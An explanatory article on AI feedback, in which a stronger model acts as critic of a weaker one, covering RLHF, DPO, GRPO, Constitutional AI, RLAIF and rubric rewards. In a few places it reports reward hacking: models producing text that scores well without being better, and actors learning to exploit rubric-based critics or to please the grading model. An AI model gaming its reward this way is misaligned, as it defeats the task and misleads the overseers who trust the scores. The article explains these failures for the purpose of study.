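# Using a stronger language model as a critic of a weaker one: AI feedback in place of human labels and learned reward models

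## What is a model critic, and what does it replace?

A model critic is a language model that judges what another language model writes, so that the other model can learn from the judgement or correct its answer. The critic is usually stronger than the model that writes the answers, which is called the actor. Researchers also call the actor a policy or a student, and the critic a judge, a labeler or a supervisor. Before model critics, developers paid people to compare answers and then trained a separate model to predict what those people would choose. AI feedback is the general term for a model's judgement used in place of a human's.

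A school problem shows the division of labour. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly reduces 568° to 208°, since the cosine repeats every 360°. Its third step then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign on the right-hand side. This leads to cos(−28°) and then cos 28°, but the correct answer is 152.

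In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions, including this one, and had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the earliest error in each. They then asked general language models, including the larger QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's GPT-4o, to act as critics and give the number of the first faulty step. On the cosine problem, a competent critic points to the third step and explains that the sign is wrong. Checking only the final answer would also have caught this mistake, but it misses many others. Even when the final answer was right, 51.8% of solutions to the hardest problems in the collection contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems.

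The critic's judgement can take different forms. Given two attempts at the cosine problem, it can pick the better one, which yields a preference label. It can score a single attempt, say 3 out of 10. Or it can write a critique, which explains what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it. Writing a critique takes more understanding than locating the faulty line. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly identified the second step of a solution about counting handshakes as the faulty one, but then gave the corrected answer as 22 instead of 12.

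### The pipeline that the critic changes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted people to supply it, but their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score by hand. So they showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which was better. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and scored everything the contractors didn't see. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

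Researchers later applied the scheme to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it with a team of 40 contractors to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
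2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, for which there were no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers.

The effect was large enough that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

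Step 2 has to turn choices into numbers, and the usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores counts. With equal scores the probability is 50%, with a gap of one point it is 73%, and with a gap of three it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss

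$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the labels, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater turned down. In words, the reward model pays a penalty whenever it gives the rater's choice too low a probability. If it puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts that answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31.

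Step 3 then looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the product of step 1. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength. It is needed because the reward model was trained on the starting model's answers and becomes unreliable on very different text. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining a higher reward without doing the task better.

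### DPO, GRPO and the other "critic"

RLHF is cumbersome because a developer has to train several models and generate new text throughout the last stage. Two later methods each do without one of the models.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, the same equation reads

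$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, and it is very expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The loss that remains contains nothing except the probabilities of the two models:

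$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. It involves no reinforcement learning. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO still needs preference labels, but either a person or a model can produce them.

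Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, keeps the reinforcement learning and drops a different network. Ouyang and colleagues had used an algorithm called PPO, which compares each reward with a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected at that point. A value function supplies the baseline, and it is typically a network about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train well, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) while the value function has to be accurate at every one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaces it with simple arithmetic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

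$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 10. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last answer more likely and the other three less so. A judge who is two points too harsh on every answer changes nothing, because the mean falls by the same two points. A judge who gives every answer the same score teaches nothing at all.

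According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO keeps the current model, the reference model and the value function in memory, while GRPO keeps only the first two, saving one full set of model weights. GRPO does not change where the rewards come from. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model.

The word "critic" has two meanings that newcomers may confuse. In reinforcement learning, it has long meant the value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come but does not independently judge quality. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this older meaning when it describes GRPO as a method that omits the critic model. A model critic produces the reward itself, or a written correction. A GRPO run can therefore lack a critic in the older sense while a large language model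 grades every answer.

### Which costs the critic removes

A model critic can eliminate both the human annotation and the reward model training in RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it. Many methods eliminate only the annotation.

The idea originated in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without becoming evasive, using no human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

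In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful text. It then criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this four times per prompt. In one example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then wrote in its critique that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and advised against it in the revision. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the revised answers. They found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, even those from their model with 52 billion parameters, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well.

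The reinforcement learning stage followed RLHF, except that a model supplied the harmlessness labels instead of people. The model from the supervised stage wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model received both, together with a principle, as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to options A and B became the label, so the label also recorded how strong the preference was. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons, and they still trained a single reward model on the combined data.

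Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) removed the human comparisons altogether in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In what they call the canonical version of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large model, the critic, labels pairs of answers. A small reward model learns from those labels, and the actor trains against this approximation of the critic's preferences. They also tried direct scoring, in which the critic itself grades each answer during training.

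| Method | Human preference labels | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes | yes |
| DPO on human labels | yes | no |
| Constitutional AI | for helpfulness only | yes |
| Canonical RLAIF | no | yes |
| DPO on AI labels | no | no |
| Direct scoring | no | no |

Even in the last two rows, people have to write the principles or the grading instructions, and often the first demonstrations. For their summarising task, for example, Lee and colleagues began with a model fine-tuned on summaries that people had written.

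### What makes a critic "stronger"

*Constitutional AI* used a critic no stronger than the actor, and in the supervised stage the two were the same model. Later work often uses a stronger critic, but researchers mean different things by "stronger."

The most obvious way a critic can be stronger is by being larger. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used the Large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the critic and the Extra-Small version as the actor. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) uses two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with the 120-billion-parameter version as the critic and the 20-billion-parameter version as the actor.

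A critic can also be given more computation to reason before it answers. Another of Chen's pairs uses GPT-5.4 as both critic and actor, with high reasoning effort for the critic and low for the actor. It is unclear how much stronger this makes the critic, because both settings scored 92.8% when working alone on a test of graduate-level science questions.

The critic may instead know something that the actor does not, most often the correct answer. This helps people too. The experts whom Zheng and colleagues hired only had to find errors, but they still hesitated over Olympiad-level problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. It can help a model just as much, because comparing an answer with a key is much easier than working the answer out. A critic that knows the answer to the cosine problem is 152 can reject 28 at once, even if it is no larger than the actor and could not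 have solved the problem itself. It would still have to find the missing minus sign on its own.

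## How does a critic's judgement become a reward?

Training needs a number for each answer or a label for each pair of answers, but a critic produces text. Developers have four main ways to turn that text into numbers or labels: they can ask the critic to pick the better of two answers, score each answer alone, compare all the answers in a group, or check each answer against a list of criteria. Each method discards some of what the critic could have reported, which affects what the weaker model can learn.

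### Preference labels

Lee and colleagues built their labelling prompt from up to four parts. A preamble introduces the task with either a short question about which answer is better or detailed instructions like those human raters receive. Worked examples can follow. The input, such as a Reddit post, and two candidate summaries come next. The prompt ends with a few words such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token is "1" or "2".

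A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the critic doesn't need to write that token. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.48 and "2" has 0.12, the label is 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "2". Like the labels in *Constitutional AI*, this is a soft label, which keeps the strength of the preference. To have the critic reason before choosing, which is optional, the researchers first replaced the prompt's closing words with a request to explain which summary is better. They then added the explanation to the original prompt and read the two probabilities as before.

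Critics tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair once in each order and averaged the results. If the critic gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.7. A critic that gave 0.9 to whichever summary came first would produce 0.9 and 0.1 for A, which average to 0.5. Training on that label pushes the reward model to score the two summaries equally, which may be wrong but does less damage than a confident label favouring the worse one.

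The reward model learns from soft labels with a small change to the usual loss. If $p$ is the critic's probability for answer 1 and $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is the gap between the reward model's scores, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

With $p = 1$ this is the loss for ordinary human labels, and it keeps falling as the gap widens, even if the rater only slightly preferred one answer. With $p = 0.7$ the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, at a gap of about 0.85 points. When the critic's preference is weak, the reward model therefore learns to give the two answers similar scores.

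The reward model becomes outdated during reinforcement learning because the actor's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. In the summarising task, for example, the trained actor's summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the model it started from. Developers can periodically collect fresh labels and train a new reward model, but this takes a lot of time.

The critic labels each pair of responses once, before reinforcement learning begins, and a small reward model then produces the many scores that training requires. This makes preference labels a good choice when the critic is very large or slow. The labels also form a dataset that other developers can inspect and reuse.

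*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is an early public dataset of AI feedback. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each of its 63,967 prompts. The pool ranged from OpenAI's GPT-4 to small open models, and it included several sizes of the same model family so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers and a reward model could not use style to predict quality. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each grade, and gave a reason for its choice.

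Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 grade four answers on separate aspects of quality, showing it all four in one prompt to keep its standard constant. In a separate pass, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer alone and gave it one overall grade. The researchers trained one reward model on the averaged aspect grades and another on the overall grades. On three of four sets of human preferences, the two models did about equally well. On the fourth, which none of the training data covered, the aspect-grade model agreed with people 65.2% of the time and the overall-grade model 62.0%. The difference could come from splitting quality into aspects or from grading the answers side by side, since the aspect grades involved both.

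In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned these grades into preference pairs for DPO. Their actor was Mistral 7B, an open model they had first fine-tuned on dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each prompt, they averaged each answer's aspect grades, took the answer with the highest average as the preferred one, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They chose at random because always picking the worst would have made the pairs too easy and too similar. Training typically took only two to four hours on 16 GPUs because the actor didn't have to generate any text.

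The resulting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times its size and was trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models in mathematics and coding. GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so part of Zephyr's lead over Llama 2 Chat may come from having learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

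Zephyr's training discarded much of GPT-4's judgement by reducing sixteen grades per prompt to a single preference between two answers. An answer with an average grade of 4.75 gets the same "better" label whether the other answer averages 4.5 or 1.5. The answers also came from other models, so the labels did not cover mistakes peculiar to Zephyr. DPO on a fixed dataset has no reward model that could become outdated as the actor changes, but its labels have the same weakness because they describe text that the actor may never write.

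### Direct scoring

Direct scoring keeps the critic in the training loop. For summaries, Lee and colleagues instructed the critic to act as an expert rater and give a score from 1 to 10, with 1 for an awful summary and 10 for a perfect one. The prompt ended with "SCORE:", and they again used probabilities. They took the critic's probability for each of the ten scores, rescaled these to add up to one, and computed the average

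$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the critic puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the scores 6, 7 and 8, their weighted average is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. Subtracting 5.5 and dividing by 4.5 does this, turning 7.1 into about 0.36.

The simpler method is to use the score the critic writes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a version in which a program extracts a score from 1 to 10 and uses 5 if it can't find one, so a formatting error by the critic gives the actor a mediocre grade. Written scores are also coarse. The critic would most likely write 7 both in the example above and for an answer with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, whose average is only 6.9. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the probability-weighted average for this reason, on a scale from 0 to 9, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges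 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

There is also a mathematical argument for using the average. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a critic trained only on exact matches learns to ignore the order of scores, even though 4 is a much better guess than 1 when the right score is 5. They prove that the expected value of the true score has the smallest squared error of any estimate and the highest correlation with the true scores. The critic's weighted average approximates this value if its probabilities are realistic.

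Under GRPO, the scores then become advantages. Suppose the actor writes four answers to one prompt and the critic scores them 7.1, 5.0, 6.0 and 7.9. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation about 1.10, so the advantages are

$$0.55, \quad -1.37, \quad -0.46, \quad 1.28.$$

GRPO pushes hardest against the second answer. Rescaling the scores to between −1 and 1 beforehand would change nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread. Rescaling mattered for Lee and colleagues because they used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's spread. In REINFORCE, the size of the reward determines how much it counts relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

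GRPO also discards the size of the differences. Had the critic given scores of 6.56, 6.35, 6.45 and 6.64, the four advantages would have been the same. The gap between best and worst would have been 0.29 points instead of 2.9, and could easily have been noise in the critic's judgement, but it would have moved the actor just as far. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, are among those who subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so that smaller differences in score produce smaller differences in advantage.

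Direct scoring suits long training runs in which the actor changes a lot, because the critic scores the actor's current answers. Human raters also preferred summaries from actors trained this way to those from canonical RLAIF with a critic of the same size. However, the critic has to run on every answer throughout training.

Scores are harder to trust than preferences. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems. A 7 for one prompt may not mean the same as a 7 for another. Answers to the same prompt often get nearly the same score, which gives GRPO little training signal. As the actor learns to satisfy the easy or stylistic parts of the task, scores on those parts cluster near the top, while harder qualities such as the use of evidence remain poor.

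### Comparison within a group

GRPO only uses differences between answers to the same prompt, so a developer can ask the critic for those differences directly. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the critic compares every pair of answers in a group of $G$, and the reward of answer $i$ is its win rate, the share of the other answers that it beats:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the critic prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j\big].$$

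If the critic's preferences among the four earlier answers agree with its scores, the answer that scored 7.9 beats the other three and gets a reward of 1, which is its win rate. The rest get 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The advantages, from best to worst, are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, close to the earlier ones. But any four answers that the critic ranks without contradiction produce these same numbers, whether they are all excellent, all poor or far apart in quality. The signal weakens when the critic contradicts itself. For example, if three answers beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each has a win rate of one half, so their rewards don't distinguish them.

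Comparing all pairs is slow. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the critic judges each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training this way took about six times as long as training with separate scores. Yang and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons with a knockout tournament. The critic compares eight answers in random pairs, guided by a list of criteria for the prompt. The four winners each earn a point and meet in new pairs, and this continues until one answer is left, after seven comparisons. The tournament can be repeated with a new draw. Each answer's reward is its total points, rescaled so that the best answer in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

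They tested this on long research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the critic and the 7-billion-parameter version as the actor. The table gives overall scores on a benchmark called Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data. Before training, the actor scored 32.13.

| Source of the reward | Critic calls per prompt | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
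| Separate scores, best of five variants | 8 | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Comparisons did better than separate scores early on, but by the end of the second pass the best variant using separate scores had caught up with the win rate over all pairs. The ranking of the tournaments was erratic, with three rounds giving the best result after one pass and the worst after two. Each row comes from a single training run, and the swings between similar settings are about as large as the gaps between methods. The critic model also graded the benchmark, so these results partly measure how well the actor learned to match the critic's preferences. The experiment supports using comparisons for long, open-ended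 answers, but it can't show how many comparisons are enough.

A critic can also rank the whole group of answers in one call. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested this on problems that combine images and text. Across repeated judgements of the same answers, the variance of the rewards was 0.026 when the critic scored each answer separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. This may be because the critic's standards shift slightly between calls, while within a single call it judges every answer by the same standard.

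The average of all these rewards cannot rise, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. In any group without ties, the win rates average one half. Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament, in which GRPO trains each answer to beat the others in its group. The actor can still improve, as it did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, because every update favours the answers that won. But the average reward doesn't show this improvement, so developers need a separate measure of progress during training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, regularly compared their actor's answers with those of GPT-4o.

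Gao and colleagues also prove that, with rewards of this kind, GRPO does not in general optimize any fixed objective. This may matter little if the critic's preferences are consistent, but if they are cyclic (it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), training is not guaranteed to converge.

### Rubrics and reference answers

A critic asked only for a score or preference uses its own standard of what counts as good. Developers can set part of that standard by giving the critic a reference answer to compare with, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the prompt. A critic can judge most criteria with a yes or no. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the common scheme, in which the critic checks each criterion independently and the answer earns the weight of each one it satisfies. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula that also allows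 partial credit, by multiplying each weight by a score for that criterion.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide by the total weight so that rewards are comparable between prompts:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematics problems with a known solution are a special case, with a rubric that has only one item: the final answer is correct. For medicine and science, OpenAI models wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items per prompt, with reference answers to guide them. Each item was essential (with a weight of 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

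They also tried a looser method, in which the critic reads the rubric and gives the whole answer one score from 1 to 10. This did best overall, which suggests that the fixed weights were not very good. The actor was Qwen2.5-7B and the critic GPT-4o-mini. On HealthBench, a test in which rubrics written by physicians grade answers to medical conversations, the different rewards led to these results:

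- 23.9% with a plain score from 1 to 10
- 31.7% with a score from 1 to 10 and a reference answer for comparison
- 32.0% with a model-written rubric made without a reference answer
- 35.9% with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer
- 34.8% with a rubric written by people.

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the total gain, and a rubric written without one did about as well. The test somewhat favours rubrics because it uses them for grading, but actors trained with rubrics also improved on multiple-choice science questions, which don't involve rubrics. In a separate check, rubrics helped critics of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and helped the smaller critics most.

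Rubrics therefore suit tasks where experts can say what a good answer must contain but no program can check it. A reference answer is enough when good answers closely resemble one another. A critic given either one can still be fooled, and actors have learned to exploit critics that used a rubric.

Adding up the weights loses information. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has one item of each kind: the answer names the right diagnosis (essential), recommends a follow-up test (important), mentions home care (optional) and avoids a dangerous drug (pitfall). One answer names the diagnosis and avoids the drug but does nothing else. Another misses the diagnosis but satisfies the other three items. Both earn 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, and GRPO treats them as equally good.

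Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria as exam questions that all measure one hidden quality $z$ of the answer. Criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and the probability that an answer satisfies it is

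$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty passes half the time. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the actor changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the full pattern of passes and failures, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. Two answers with the same points can now get different rewards, depending on which criteria they satisfied.

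With GPT-5.5 as the critic and Qwen3.5-4B as the actor, this method raised the share of satisfied criteria by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition only once, so part of that gain may be luck. The method can also reduce the number of critic calls. Judging eight answers on ten criteria takes 80 calls per prompt if each call covers one criterion. When the critic judged only the half of the criteria likely to be most informative about the current answers, the actor finished within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of all criteria. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to satisfy every criterion, which may not hold for a rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity.

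A rubric, like a reward model, can stop being useful as the actor changes. If all the answers in a group satisfy a criterion, or none do, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happens when the actor, Qwen3-4B, trains on medical questions. In 35.69% of cases every answer satisfied the criterion and in 25.19% none did, so about 61% of the critic's verdicts had no effect. Changing the criterion's weight doesn't help, because it still adds the same amount to every reward.

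When every answer passes a criterion, *RuACT* has a model split it into finer ones that the current answers satisfy to different degrees. When every answer fails a criterion, the actor usually has the ability to meet it but doesn't do so without being told. Stating the criterion in the prompt raised the success rate from 1.13% to 91.25%. *RuACT* therefore uses a copy of the actor with the failed criteria in its prompt as a teacher, and trains the actor to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing those criteria. Together, these changes raised the average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.52% to 59.12%. *EvoRubrics* addresses the same problem by training a rubric writer alongside the actor.

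Even with a detailed rubric, the actor usually receives one number for the whole answer, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token. If a web page fails because of one broken button, training also makes the working code less likely. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a model that writes small web applications. An application with invalid code gets a reward of 0, one that crashes gets 0.1, and one that runs gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements it violates. For each violation, the critic also identifies the lines of code probably responsible.

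If the application has a negative advantage, the faulty lines count three times as much as the rest in the update, and related lines count one and a half times as much. If it has a positive advantage, the faulty lines keep their normal weight and everything else counts 1.2 times, so training reinforces the mistakes less than the rest of the code. The trained model passed 41.25% of the tasks in a benchmark of such applications, 14.4 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. That gain comes from the whole training setup, not just the line-by-line weights.

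## How can written critiques improve a weaker model's reasoning?

A critique of the cosine solution could point the actor to the missing minus sign in the third step, whereas a score would show only that the solution was wrong somewhere. This extra information matters most on problems the actor never gets right. GRPO provides no learning signal when eight wrong solutions all get the same low score, but a critique of any one of them might help the actor write a correct solution.

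Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods along a "compression spectrum", from those that keep the full text of a critique to those that reduce each judgement to a single number. They treat feedback that changes a model's weights separately from feedback that only helps with the task at hand, though critiques can be used for both.

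### The critique-and-revise loop

In the basic procedure, the actor answers a question, the critic writes a critique of the answer, and the actor revises it. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the actor has to count the positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20. The actor rewrote this as (x + 2)² < 16 and answered 5. The critic approved the first step, marked the second as wrong, and explained that the left-hand side was fine but the right-hand side should have stayed at 20. With this critique in its prompt, the actor started again from (x + 2)² < 20, found that only 1 and 2 satisfy it, and answered 2.

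That critique also included the correct count, 2. The actor may have reached this answer by repairing its second step or by copying it from the critique, and the final answer is the same either way. This ambiguity affects much of the research on critiques, because a critic can raise the actor's accuracy by giving good advice or by solving the problem for it.

Developers use the loop in three ways. They can run it whenever a user asks a question and return the revision. This leaves the actor unchanged but requires a critic for every answer. They can also collect successful revisions and train the actor on them, so that it later solves such problems without a critic. Or they can keep the actor fixed and train the critic to write critiques that lead to better revisions.

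Running the loop on every answer can do harm, because the critic may object to a correct one. Suppose the actor starts with accuracy $a$, and the loop repairs a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones. Its accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

If critiques lead the actor to fix $f$ = 30% of its wrong answers and spoil $b$ = 10% of its right ones, an actor that starts at 20% accuracy rises to 42%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. The critic's false alarms do more harm to a better actor because it has more right answers to spoil.

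### AutoMathCritique

Xi and colleagues wanted to train critics without paying people to write critiques. In November 2024 they presented AutoMathCritique, a pipeline that produced 76,321 step-by-step critiques. About half concern grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the rest concern harder competition problems from the MATH dataset.

The pipeline starts by producing wrong solutions, preferably ones whose mistakes are already known. The actor, Meta's Llama3-8B, generated them in three ways:

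- It solved a problem repeatedly until it made a mistake.
- It took a correct solution and rewrote everything after a certain step with more randomness in its choice of words, so that any error had to come after that step.
- It took a correct solution, inserted a mistake of a common type at a known step, and continued from there to a wrong answer.

GPT-4o then wrote critiques identifying the first error in each solution. For solutions from the first method, the researchers gave it a correct solution to compare with. For the second, they gave it a correct solution and the likely starting point of the error, and for the third, the exact place and nature of the mistake. GPT-4o also critiqued correct solutions without any hints, and the researchers discarded critiques in which it marked any step as wrong.

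To filter the critiques of wrong solutions, the researchers had the actor revise its solution ten times with each critique, and kept the critique if more than three revisions were correct. Requiring only one correct revision would have let in useless critiques that the actor ignored while solving the problem by itself. Crowdworkers checked random samples of the remaining critiques and judged 1.2% to be of low quality. But a critique that gave away the answer would have passed this filter easily.

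Xi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter critic and a 70-billion-parameter critic on this data. They separately trained an 8-billion-parameter actor and included 8,000 revisions written by GPT-4 in its training data to teach it how to use a critique. The table shows the actor's accuracy after one round of critique and revision, and how the critics performed on MATH.

| Critic | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH | Correct verdicts on MATH | Wrong MATH answers repaired |
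|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 17.2% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4% | 25.6% | 51.3% | 14.3% |
| Trained 8B critic | 63.3% | 24.3% | 75.7% | 16.2% |
| Trained 70B critic | 76.9% | 33.9% | 82.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 40.0% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

The larger trained critic came fairly close to GPT-4o, and even the 8B critic, which was no larger than the actor, added 7 to 8.5 points. On MATH, the 8B critic gave far better verdicts than GPT-3.5-Turbo and led to more repairs, yet the actor ended up slightly less accurate. Applied to these figures, the formula above implies that the 8B critic led the actor to change about 37% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with about 20% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which would explain the lower accuracy.

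Xi and colleagues had the actor attempt each problem 100 times and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often it succeeded. The critic made little difference on the easiest problems and helped much more on the harder ones.

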